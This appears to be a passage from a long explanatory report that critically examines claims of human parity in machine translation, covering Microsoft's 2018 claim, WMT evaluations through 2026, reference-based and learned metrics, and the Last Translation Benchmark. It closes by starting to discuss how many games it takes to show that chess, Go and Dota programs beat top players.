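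Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, discuss the problem in terms of *statistical power*, the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. They point out that a tie in a low-power test shows only that the test is weak. When they re-evaluated Microsoft's system with enough ratings, it tied with the corrected Google output, which is not evidence of parity with human translators. They concluded that the system had not reached parity on this test set, but that the result could not be generalized to machine translation as a whole.

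*What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) reports a blind study in which the machine's output had more faulty segments than the professionals', but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that either the two were equal or the sample was too small, and that assessing parity would require a larger one.

Showing equality requires an *equivalence test*. Before collecting any data, the researchers state a margin, the largest difference they would still call equal. They then have to show that the true difference probably lies inside that margin, usually by checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference falls entirely within it. A small study fails this test because its interval is wide, but it is more likely to succeed under Microsoft's definition.

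Someone has to choose the margin, and no choice is obviously right. Suppose raters compare a human translation with a machine's and may call a tie. We might count the two as equal if raters who have a preference choose the human translation 45% to 55% of the time. Even if the two really were equal, a study would need about 860 independent preferences to have an 80% chance of passing this test. None of the studies in this section set a margin in advance.

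### Sentences and whole articles

Microsoft's raters saw each sentence on its own. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether raters would notice more if they read whole articles. They paid professional translators, who had an average of 13.7 years' experience, about $1,700 in total to compare the human and machine translations that Microsoft had published. Each rater saw both translations, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. Four raters compared them with the Chinese source and judged *adequacy*, how well a translation expresses the original meaning. Four others saw only the English and judged *fluency*. Every rater judged both isolated sentences and whole articles.

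| What the raters judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, isolated sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, isolated sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When raters judged isolated sentences for adequacy, the machine's lead was not statistically significant, which agrees with Microsoft's result. In the other three rows, the raters significantly preferred the human translation.

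Leaving out ties, the human translation's share of the preferences for adequacy rose from 45.5% for sentences to 58.4% for articles, a clear difference of about 2.5 times its standard error. This direct comparison is needed because a significant result for articles and a non-significant one for sentences do not by themselves show that context made the difference. For fluency, the share rose from 62% to 69%, which could easily be chance.

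The sentence ratings would not have passed an equivalence test either. The human translation won 86 of the 189 preferences, which gives a 90% interval from about 39.5% to 51.5%. The lower end is well below the equivalence margin of 45% to 55%, so the data are compatible with equality but also with a considerable lead for the machine.

Läubli and colleagues changed the raters, the rating method and the amount of context, so they did not present their study as a replication. But their professional raters did not prefer the human translation on isolated sentences, so the change of raters cannot fully explain the result on articles.

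Some errors are visible only when sentences are read together. One article in the test set was about an app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Within six sentences, Microsoft's system translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw only one of these sentences might well accept the name, especially without knowing Chinese, but a reader of the whole article would be unsure whether the names referred to the same app. The system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep the name consistent.

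### Source texts and raters

About half of the Chinese sentences in the test set had been translated from English. WMT's organisers had started with roughly equal numbers of Chinese and English news sentences and had each half translated into the other language. Microsoft's system was therefore translating the sentences that began in English back into English.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) suspected that this favoured the machine, because translated text, which linguists call *translationese*, tends to be simpler and more regular than original text. In samples of equal length, the sentences first written in Chinese had a vocabulary about 13% more varied than the translated ones.

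Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences. They worked through each article in order and could see the neighbouring sentences. Toral and colleagues turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that estimates strength from many comparisons. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On sentences first written in English, Microsoft's system scored 1.06 and the human translation 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

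The same team then reanalyzed the ratings that Microsoft had collected from its crowd workers. On sentences first written in Chinese, these workers had also scored the human translation higher, by about 5 points out of 100. The difference was significant when those sentences were analyzed alone but narrowly missed significance in an analysis of the full set. Despite the borderline p-values, this is strong evidence against the claim, because the reanalysis uses Microsoft's own raters, slider and isolated sentences and changes only the choice of texts.

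The translated half also contained some poor human translations. One sentence was originally "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover" (DTLA is downtown Los Angeles). It was clumsily translated into Chinese, and Microsoft's human translator then turned the Chinese into "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". The machine's version was "DTLA's open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Both professional raters preferred the machine's version, and most readers would agree. Toral and colleagues suspected that an inexperienced translator had written the human versions, or that someone had lightly edited a machine's output.

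The history of the test set also undermines a less famous claim by Hassan and colleagues, that their system was significantly better than non-professional translators. This claim is closer than the headline one to the 2016 milestone, whose comparison group is bilingual people with no skill at translation. The evidence was that the English version supplied with the test set averaged only 62.1 points. But about half of that version was the original English news, not a translation, and raters may have marked it down only because the Chinese was a loose translation of it. None of the re-tests compared the system with amateurs on suitable texts, so they did not settle this claim.

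The skill of the raters also seems to have mattered. On sentences first written in Chinese, the two professionals rated the human translation 1.05 points above Microsoft's system, while the three researchers rated it only 0.38 points higher, a difference that was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more often, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.25, against 0.13 for the researchers. Both figures are low, and two professionals are too few to generalize from. The researchers were not crowd workers like Microsoft's raters, so the comparison does not show exactly how lenient those raters had been.

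### Counting the errors

Raters' preferences don't show what is wrong with the translation they like less. To find out, members of both groups worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They ordered a second human translation from a different company, which had a native English speaker revise it for fluency. A bilingual member of the team then marked the errors in all three translations of 150 sentences, without knowing which translation was which. The table shows how many of the 150 sentences had at least one error of each kind.

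| Kind of error | Microsoft's human translation | Second human translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Missing word | 37 | 69 | 56 |
| Wrong or inconsistent name | 16 | 19 | 30 |
| Wrong word order | 1 | 4 | 17 |
| Error visible only in context | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Any error | 81 | 103 | 118 |

The machine translation had more errors than either human translation in most categories, but the second human translation left out more words than the machine did. In one case, the human version omitted that a series of business meetings had taken place recently. The revision for fluency had apparently removed some of the content.

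One of the machine's context errors concerned Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter. The system wrote "his family" in one place and "their hard work" in another when referring to her. Context errors were too rare in this sample for the difference between the three translations to be significant.

These counts depend heavily on how strict the marker is. Microsoft had checked 500 sentences from the same system and found incorrect words in 7.6% of them. Läubli and colleagues found a word with the wrong meaning in 48 of 150 sentences, or 32%. They used an expanded version of Microsoft's error categories and read each sentence in the context of its article, which may account for some of the gap. Because one person marked all three translations blind, their counts are useful for comparing the translations, but not as an absolute error rate.

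The second human translation also showed that the result depends heavily on which human translation the machine is compared with. When professionals judged the adequacy of whole articles, they preferred Microsoft's human translation to the second one by 64% to 27%, a larger gap than the 52% to 37% by which they preferred it to the machine's. They preferred the second translation to the machine's by only 50% to 41%, which was not a significant difference. If Microsoft had hired the second company, its claim about adequacy would have been harder to refute, although raters still found the second translation much more fluent than the machine's.

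### The 2019 claims

In the 2018 WMT translation competition, raters scored one system's English-to-Czech translations above human ones. For the 2019 competition, the organisers used only texts first written in the source language and, for many language pairs, showed raters the sentences of each article in order. Raters then scored the human English-to-Czech translations clearly above the same system's. The human translations also scored higher in 2019 when raters saw isolated sentences, so better human translations or different articles may explain part of the reversal.

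Three more claims were still made under the new rules, all involving a system from Facebook. Ng, Yee and colleagues (2019), in *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission*, reported that the system came first in all four translation directions they entered. The competition's results put the system above human translation from English to German and level with human translation from English to Russian. From German to English, it was one of several systems level with the human translation. The English-to-German lead was narrow. The machine and human translations had the same average raw score, 90.3, and the machine led only after the organisers adjusted for how strictly each rater marked.

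Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, retested all three claims on the first 20 articles in each direction, a little over 300 sentences. Fourteen raters, eight of them translators, ranked the translations side by side and could consult the whole source article. The table shows how often the translators preferred the human version, excluding ties.

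| Direction | Claim in 2019 | Human translation used | Share preferring the human | Toral's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Better than human | The only one | 51.4% | Parity |
| English to Russian | Parity | The only one | 55.1% | Human better |
| German to English | Parity | The weaker of two | 48.2% | Parity |
| German to English | Parity | The better of two | 59.7% | Human better |

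For German to English, the original raters did not need to read German because they compared each translation with a human reference. They also rated a second human translation alongside the machine translations. Toral used BLEU to measure how similar the three versions were. The machine's output scored 35.9 against the reference, while the second human translation scored 21.9. Yet the translators in Toral's study thought the second translation was better than the reference. The original raters had therefore probably made the same mistake as BLEU, marking down the better human translation because it differed from the worse one.

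Translation training affected raters' judgments less consistently than in the earlier studies. The one non-translator who judged German to English preferred the machine to the better human translation by 66% to 19%, while both translators preferred the human one. But in the Russian test, non-translators favoured the human translation about as strongly as translators did.

Toral thus rejected every claim except parity from English to German, including the stronger claim that the machine was better in that direction. The finding of parity again rests on the lack of a significant difference. The human translation won 222 of 432 preferences, which gives a 90% interval from about 47% to just over 55%. That extends just beyond the margin of 45% to 55%, though it would fit well within 40% to 60%. The preferences came from only two translators, one of whom leaned towards the human translation and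 the other slightly towards the machine's. Toral also suspected that the human translation could have been better. The result is better evidence of parity than Microsoft's, but it covers only one pair of languages, one kind of text and one human translation.

### Designing a better test

Läubli and colleagues drew five recommendations from their experiments:

- Use professional translators as raters.
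- Have them judge whole documents instead of single sentences.
- Have them judge fluency as well as adequacy.
- Do not revise the human translations so heavily for fluency that they lose content.
- Use texts first written in the source language.

Toral endorsed the first two and added that raters should compare translations with the source text instead of a reference.

The case for using original source texts is particularly good because it holds for Microsoft's own ratings as well as the new ones. The evidence for judging whole documents is also fairly strong. The evidence on raters is thinner because each study had only a handful of professionals. Most people who use machine translation are not translators, and Toral asks whether it should count as parity if they see no difference between a machine's work and a professional's but an expert does. No experiment can settle this question, but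 counting it as parity would be risky wherever readers rely on a distinction that only an expert would notice was missing.

None of the five recommendations concerns statistics, so a study could follow them all and still mistake a weak test's failure to find a difference for evidence of parity. Judging whole documents makes this more likely, because a rater may give only one verdict per article. The 200 article ratings for adequacy in 2018 produced 178 preferences. That was enough to detect a large difference, but showing equality to within five percentage points would take nearly five times as many. As a compromise, Toral had raters judge every sentence with the rest of the article visible, which yields many more ratings for the same amount of reading. However, sentences from one article tend to share their faults, so 300 sentences from 20 articles provide less evidence than 300 independent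 ones.

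## How good is machine translation now, compared with people?

For ordinary text between widely used languages, the best systems translate about as well as the professionals researchers hire for tests, and often better. People still did better in recent tests for some languages, including Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese. Most systems still fail on the difficult passages in the Last Translation Benchmark, which people can translate. These results are harder to interpret than those of 2018 and 2019, because raters, reference translations and automatic metrics miss many of the remaining errors.

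### Two ways to mark a translation

In the disputes of 2018 and 2019, raters mostly ranked translations or scored them with a slider. At WMT, the annual translation competition, raters now mark individual errors using one of two methods.

Suppose a German leaflet contains the sentence "Die Patientin darf das Medikament nicht vor dem Essen nehmen" (the patient must not take the medicine before eating), and a program translates it as "The patient may take the medicine before the eating."

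Under *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), a professional translator marks each error and gives it a category, such as omission or grammar, and a severity, such as minor or major. Fixed weights, which vary between studies, then convert each error into penalty points, and the points are added up to give the score. For example, *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) counts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one.

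Under *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), the annotator marks errors and their severity without categorizing them, then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. This score should be more reliable than a slider rating alone because the annotator has the errors fresh in mind.

| | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|
| The missing "not" | Omission, major: 5 points | Major |
| "the eating" | Grammar, minor: 1 point | Minor |
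| Score | 6 penalty points, from the weights | Perhaps 20 out of 100, chosen by the annotator |

The two methods can disagree. Under MQM, a long paragraph with six slightly awkward phrases also gets 6 penalty points, although it is far less dangerous than the sentence about the medicine. An ESA annotator could give the paragraph 85 and the sentence 20. Another might give the sentence 50 because the rest of it is fine, and no rule determines which score is right.

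### The 2025 competition

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings for 16 language pairs, 14 by ESA and two by MQM. The organisers had adopted much of what critics of the earlier parity claims wanted. Every text was originally written in the source language, and raters saw the source and judged paragraphs of about 100 words in the context of the whole document.

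The organisers also made the test harder. For news, social media and speech, they used a program that predicts from the source text alone how badly systems will translate it, and kept the documents with the worst predictions. The English news consisted of opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than reports. The speech came from YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds, and the systems could work from automatic transcripts, which contained mistakes.

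Professional agencies supplied human translations for 15 of the pairs, and raters scored these along with the machines' output. The table gives the average scores. A rank is given as a range where neighbouring entries did not differ significantly. The negative scores in two of the rows are MQM penalties, so closer to zero is better.

| Language pair | Human | Best machine | Rank of the human translation | Raters |
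|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 1 | Professional translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 1 | Professional translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 1 | Professional translators or linguists |
| Japanese to Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | 1 | Professional translators |
| English to Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 | 1–3 | Professional translators |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 11–13 | Professional translators or linguists |
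| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 1 | Paid bilingual crowd |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 2–3 | Paid bilingual crowd |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 2 | Paid bilingual crowd |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 5–8 | Paid bilingual crowd |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 6 | Paid bilingual crowd |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 9–11 | Paid bilingual crowd |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 3–4 | University linguists, researchers and students |
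| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | 4–6 | University linguists, researchers and students |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 9–12 | University linguists, researchers and students |

The human translation was in the top group for six of the 15 pairs. In the other nine, at least one machine was significantly better. Comparing one human translation with the best of about 18 machines favours the machines a little, since one of them may have scored well by luck. But luck cannot explain much of the result, because a single general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, equalled or beat the human translation in ten pairs.

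The type of rater may matter more. Human translations reached the top group in five of the six language pairs rated by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the other nine. If the type of rater made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would arise by chance about once in 90 times. The two sets of pairs also involved different languages, so this does not prove that the less specialised raters overlooked machine errors. But it fits the evidence from 2018, when professional translators favoured the human version more strongly than researchers did.

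Some raters also worked very fast. The two who judged English to Ukrainian spent an average of 0.3 seconds per source word. That is about the pace of reading a text once, but they had to read the source and the translation, mark the errors and choose a score. The raters for English to Chinese took longer, 1.5 seconds per word, but agreed with each other less. Different raters' scores for the same passages had a correlation of 0.23 for Chinese and 0.64 for Ukrainian.

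For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience checked the official ratings by re-marking 40 documents in nine versions. The official raters had left some non-existent words unmarked, marked some correct passages as wrong, and penalised some translations heavily just for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The new ratings still put Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly ahead of the human translation, which was about level with two other machines. Gemini produced seven of the 15 error-free passages, and people produced three. One person's marking of 40 documents is limited evidence, but it suggests that the poor official ratings did not create Gemini's lead.

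The agencies' translations are also a modest standard. Kocmi and colleagues note that they may contain errors and may not be revised as carefully as a sworn translation or a published book. The Russian translation scored only 70.5, so beating it shows less than beating the Japanese one would.

### The 2026 competition

WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every 2026 system using a contrastive method, in which a rater sees several translations of the same text together. Kanojia and colleagues, who took part in the competition, recalculated results for 16 language pairs from the published ratings. The human entries were either translations made from scratch or machine translations that people had corrected, which is known as *post-editing*.

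The translations made from scratch came first overall. The post-edited ones came eighth, behind six of the competing systems, if every rated passage counts equally, but second if every document does. The weighting matters because a software document can contain dozens of short passages, whereas a spoken clip is a single passage. In the ratings of the team's own entry, spoken clips made up 20% of the passages but 66% of the documents.

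The human translators' first place is good evidence that skilled human translation remains competitive in some languages, but it does not show that people have overtaken machines again. Only six of the 16 language pairs had any human entry, and these included English to Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, in which people had already won in 2025. Raters also judged different entries on different, overlapping sets of texts, so Kanojia and colleagues treat the overall positions as descriptive only. Spanish and French were not among the 16 pairs, so we can infer little from the result about either language.

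The ratings also show that machine translation is still weaker on documents that come with a video or screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on these, compared with 88.6 on text-only documents.

### When the reference is worse than the output

Reference-based metrics depend on the stored human translation being at least as good as the machine's. If it is worse, a system can lose points for a correct translation. This problem had already affected some raters in 2019, and it matters more as machines improve.

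Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, claim in their subtitle that human references are no longer the best translation. They base this on earlier MQM ratings from WMT. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it came second for Japanese to Chinese and eighth for English to Spanish, while two English-to-German references came sixth and ninth. Depending on the language pair and year, 19% to 87% of reference passages contained at least one marked error.

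The claim is too broad. It rests on only three language pairs, and the 2025 results contradict it. That year, WMT used MQM to rate two language pairs, and the human translation was in the top group for both. In Japanese to Chinese, it ranked first alone. It would be more accurate to say that we can no longer assume the human reference is the best translation.

Kim and colleagues also tested how much a bad reference harms a metric. They took human post-edited German, Chinese and Korean references for 705 English passages and damaged each reference in seven ways, such as adding a negation, copying in source text or swapping a name. They then scored the same machine translation against the clean and the damaged reference. A reliable metric should not give the translation a higher score when the reference is damaged.

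All five reference-based metrics did badly when names in the reference translation were swapped. MetricX and xCOMET, which are neural networks trained on human ratings, scored translations higher against the damaged reference than against the intact one in 23% and 27% of passages, respectively. When only a small share of the names was wrong, as is typical of real errors, the figures rose to 30% and 38%. Swapping names also changed the ranking of nine translation systems. Up to eight of the 36 pairs switched order under chrF, a simple metric that counts shared strings of characters, and up to three did under the two trained metrics.

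Swapping names raised chrF scores by an average of 43 points out of 100. This looks odd, because a wrong name in the reference should normally make the reference less similar to an unchanged translation. A language model made the swaps and may have changed more than the names. If so, the results for the other metrics may also be distorted.

A second test, which used natural errors, is more convincing but smaller. For English to German in 2024, WMT had two human references. Kim and colleagues took 288 passages in which one reference had no marked errors and scored it as if it were a translation, using the other as the reference. chrF's correlation with human ratings was weakly positive (0.14) when the other reference was also clean, but fell to −0.16 when it was flawed, so chrF tended to prefer the worse translations. MetricX's correlation barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.24. This suggests that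 flawed references seriously harm simple metrics but do less harm to the better trained ones.

### Can automatic judges replace the reference?

One alternative is to let machines write the references. WMT (2026) announced that any references for its 2026 metrics task would be machine translations that people had edited or software had selected. Kanojia and colleagues built such a set for all 16 language pairs. For passages that people had also translated from scratch, they used chrF to rank 30 systems against each set of references, then compared the rankings with human ratings. Agreement with the ratings was 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement.

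Machine-made references are useful for comparing systems, but they can inflate the score of the model that wrote them. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the references and got the highest chrF score, although human raters ranked it eighth. Machine-made references also cannot show whether a machine has matched people, because they contain no human translations to compare it with.

Another alternative is a metric that uses only the source and the translation. Kanojia and colleagues used such metrics to choose the best of up to 26 machine translations for each document. An automatic check flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen translations as being in the wrong language, nine of them wrongly. For 51 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, the chosen translation was in fluent Russian. A person who knew neither language could spot the error if told which alphabet or letters to expect, but the metrics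 gave high scores for fluency and a close match in meaning.

Developers can also train a system to score well on the metric. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. Its developers had trained it with automatic metrics as the reward, including a version of xCOMET. Human raters placed it eighth to twelfth for English-to-Japanese translation and fifth for English-to-Icelandic.

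Some researchers now use large language models to judge translations instead. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report from Cohere, a company that makes translation models, argues that MetricX and xCOMET no longer track human ratings well and that strong language models do better. But these models have biases too. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes one that gave post-edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3 and human translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3, although human raters had ranked the translations from scratch first overall. The model may rank translations lower when they move further from the wording of the source, which good translators often have to do.

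There is some evidence that automatic metrics can now score translations as well as people do. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked metrics and human annotators together by how well they agreed with a separate set of human ratings. They found that the best metrics often did as well as the annotators or better, but they warn against concluding that translation evaluation is solved.

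That caution is sensible, because agreement with raters is itself a proxy. If most raters miss a mistranslated idiom, a metric that also misses it will appear to be a better judge than an expert who catches it. Metrics can also rank systems fairly well over thousands of passages but be unreliable on a single one. When Kanojia and colleagues compared three metrics with human preferences between pairs of translations from 2025, the metrics matched people's preferences only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

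### Errors that raters miss

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) shows that ordinary ratings may now reveal little about differences in translation quality. In a sample from the 2024 competition, ESA scores could not reliably separate seven of the eight entries. The study also found that machine translations were more accurate than the human reference.

The Last Translation Benchmark, by Zouhar and colleagues, collects known translation failures. Each contributor writes a difficult input, a correct translation and one or more rules for recognising a specific failure. For the Italian question "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?", the rule requires the translation to keep the word "formaggio". Most models wrote "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. A second contributor who knows both languages checks that the example is fair and that the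 failure matters. A language model then checks new translations against the rules, which is much easier than judging their overall quality.

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 models on 911 of the hardest text examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing every rule on 37% to 44% of them, depending on which language model checked the translations. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% to 36% and Google Translate 1% to 4%. The human translations passed at least 90%, but this was a condition for including them. The selection also disadvantages the models that contributors could see while looking for failures, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't fully explain the low scores, since GPT-5.6 Luna, which contributors never saw, passed only 15% to 23%.

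The models mostly failed to notice the difficulty, but they could usually translate correctly once they knew what to look for. When they saw the rules, the average pass rate for a group of models rose from 7% to 90%. Some rules practically give away the answer, so the 90% doesn't measure their normal ability. When the models wrote their own rules first, the rate rose only to 13%.

Human raters had a milder version of the same problem. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 bilingual people to rate translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them.

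| Translation | Average score without the rules | Average score with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The human lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4 points to 23. Some of that increase reflects bias against the machine translation, because the person who wrote each human translation also wrote the rules, and a rule can make a detail seem more important than it is. But some must come from errors the raters had not noticed. Without the rules, a study with fewer ratings could easily have found a tie.

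Automatic judges did worse. Without the rules, all six language models used as judges scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations higher on average than the human ones, including on examples Gemini had failed.

Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, and contributors sometimes wrote sentences just to confuse a model. Even so, it shows that serious failures remain and that ordinary ratings understate them.

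### Translation in use

Another measure of quality is how much correction a translation needs before someone can use it. Translated, a company that sells translation, reported that the time its professional translators spent correcting machine output fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to about 2 seconds in 2022. Its benchmark for human quality was about 1 second per word, the time a professional needs to check a colleague's translation.

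By that measure, machines were improving steadily but had not caught up with people by 2022. The measure has the advantage of coming from paid work instead of a test, but it depends on the mix of texts, the editing software and how careful the editors are. An editor who trusts the machine too much works faster and misses more errors, which makes the machine look better. The figures also predate the current generation of language models, and the company has a commercial interest in showing progress.

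The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that supports people who translate Wikipedia articles with AI, studied 119 articles. Editors changed 27% of the AI-generated text, though many of the edits were presumably matters of style rather than corrections. Of the errors, 5% to 6% altered the meaning, so an article with 20 errors would contain about one that did.

An encyclopedia reader would probably miss that one error, since the sentence around it would be fluent. The Wikipedia result is compatible with the high scores at WMT because a translation can be good on average and still need someone to check it.

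### Verdicts by translator and type of text

Machines have very probably reached the 2016 milestone for translation, which was to be "about as good" as a fluent but unskilled bilingual. No major test has used amateurs as the comparison group, so the evidence is indirect. In 2025, machines beat agency translations into Czech and Chinese, two of the difficult languages that the milestone names, and came within 1.5 points of them in Egyptian Arabic. An unskilled bilingual would presumably do worse than the agencies. The main reservation is that machines make some mistakes that a bilingual person rarely would, such as the one about the cheese. If "about as good" refers to average quality, machines met the milestone roughly when the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected, but they have not met it if the phrase means never making a mistake that an ordinary bilingual would avoid.

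The best machine translation systems match or beat ordinary work by professional translators at agencies in many language pairs, at least on general texts. They had not done so in Icelandic, Estonian or Japanese by 2025, and human translation from scratch still came first overall in the partial results for 2026. There is no good evidence that they match an experienced translator whose work a second professional has revised. These tests do not include the newest models of late 2026, which may have narrowed the remaining gaps.

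The evidence does not show that machines match people at translating legal and medical texts. The WMT organisers chose subjects that raters could judge without specialist knowledge, so the results do not cover contracts or patient records. Average scores would be a poor guide anyway, because a single missing "not" can do great harm and errors accumulate over a long document. A machine may well produce a better first draft than many people, but a qualified person still needs to check it.

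**Literature.** Literary passages received the highest scores of any type of text in 2025, but this is weak evidence because the English material was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers had not selected for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues add that scoring translations by marking errors may favour one that is technically correct but loses the author's voice. Metaphors are among the most common difficulties in the Last Translation Benchmark, which also includes puns and poems that most models fail to translate. Machines can translate plain narrative competently, but nobody has shown that they match a good literary translator.

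For **languages with little training text**, results vary too much for a single verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human translation in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, but trailed it by 10 points in Icelandic. The choice of system also matters more for these languages. From English to Ukrainian, all 18 systems that people rated scored between 80 and 90, but from English to Icelandic they ranged from 78 down to 11. In Maasai, even the professional translation scored below 10 out of 100 and raters barely agreed with each other, so the test doesn't show how machines compare with people. For still smaller languages, the output can be useless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, into an Arabic question about whether someone had seen the rabbit.

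## What does it take to show that a machine beats the best players?

Judging a translation takes raters, who disagree and miss errors, whereas the rules of a game determine who won. But winning a match may not show that a machine beats the best players. That also depends on how many games were played, what the rules were, who the opponents were, and whether they could study the machine beforehand.

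### How many games?

If two equally strong players play five games without draws, there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely sequences of results. A given player wins all five games in one sequence and exactly four in another five, so the chance of winning 4–1 or better is 6/32, or about 19%. The 10–0 score that DeepMind's program AlphaStar achieved against two StarCraft professionals is much stronger evidence that one side is better, because a given side would win all ten games against an equal opponent in only one of 1,024 matches on average.

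A small advantage takes far more games to detect than a large one. At the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power, distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% takes about 780 games.

Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*, which rise and fall with results. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

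When a player rated 2,800 faces one rated 2,600, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76%. The table shows what such rating leads mean if there are no draws.

| Stronger player's win rate | Elo lead | Chance of winning a five-game match | Games needed to tell the win rate from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 59% | about 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 68% | about 190 |
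| 76% | 200 | 91% | about 27 |

The formula gives each player a single number for strength, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. This works well enough for most human players but fails badly for some opponents of Go programs.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws. If two players are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning at least two of three decisive games, so the score is almost no evidence that the machine was stronger.

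Soon after the match, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat asked in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* whether the machine was now better than the best human, and answered "No, at least not yet." They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and lost the last in 19 moves after a well-known opening blunder. They also noted that IBM had paid for its match with the champion, whereas a human challenger has to qualify against other grandmasters. Nobody knew how Deep Blue would have done against a player with a different style, such as Anatoly Karpov.

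The two sides also had unequal chances to study each other. Kasparov's games were public, but the Deep Blue team had prepared in secret with several grandmasters. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history, says that these preparations included ways to disguise the computer's strategy. According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, the team also altered the machine between games. Familiarity with the program had helped Kasparov in their 1996 match, when he lost the first game, identified weaknesses and won three of the other five.

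Kasparov asked for a 10-game rematch. He wanted to see the logs of 10 other Deep Blue games beforehand, and he wanted an independent organiser because IBM had been both his opponent and the sponsor. IBM retired the machine instead. The logs and the independent organiser would probably have improved the test more than the extra games, because in 10 games without draws, only a score of 9–1 or better is statistically significant.

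The result did prove that a computer could beat the reigning champion in a match under tournament conditions. It took longer to establish that computers were better than the best players. In 2002 a program drew 4–4 with the champion Vladimir Kramnik, and in 2005 and 2006 programs on ordinary desktop computers won matches decisively.

### AlphaGo and its successors

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, with no head start for either side. On its own, that score gives a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99% for AlphaGo's win rate against Lee. AlphaGo could have been anywhere from 160 Elo points weaker than Lee to 900 points stronger.

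Later results made the case much stronger. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, another leading player, 3–0, bringing its combined score over the two matches to 7–1. If it were only equal to its opponents, it would do that well or better just 3.5% of the time, although DeepMind had improved the program between the matches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) mentions that another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Between equal players, the chance of that is less than one in a million, and the result puts the program's win rate against such players above about 83%. Because there were four opponents, the result is also unlikely to be due to one player's style or bad form.

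### OpenAI Five and a restricted game

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities. In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champion team, 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the match and the limits on the game.

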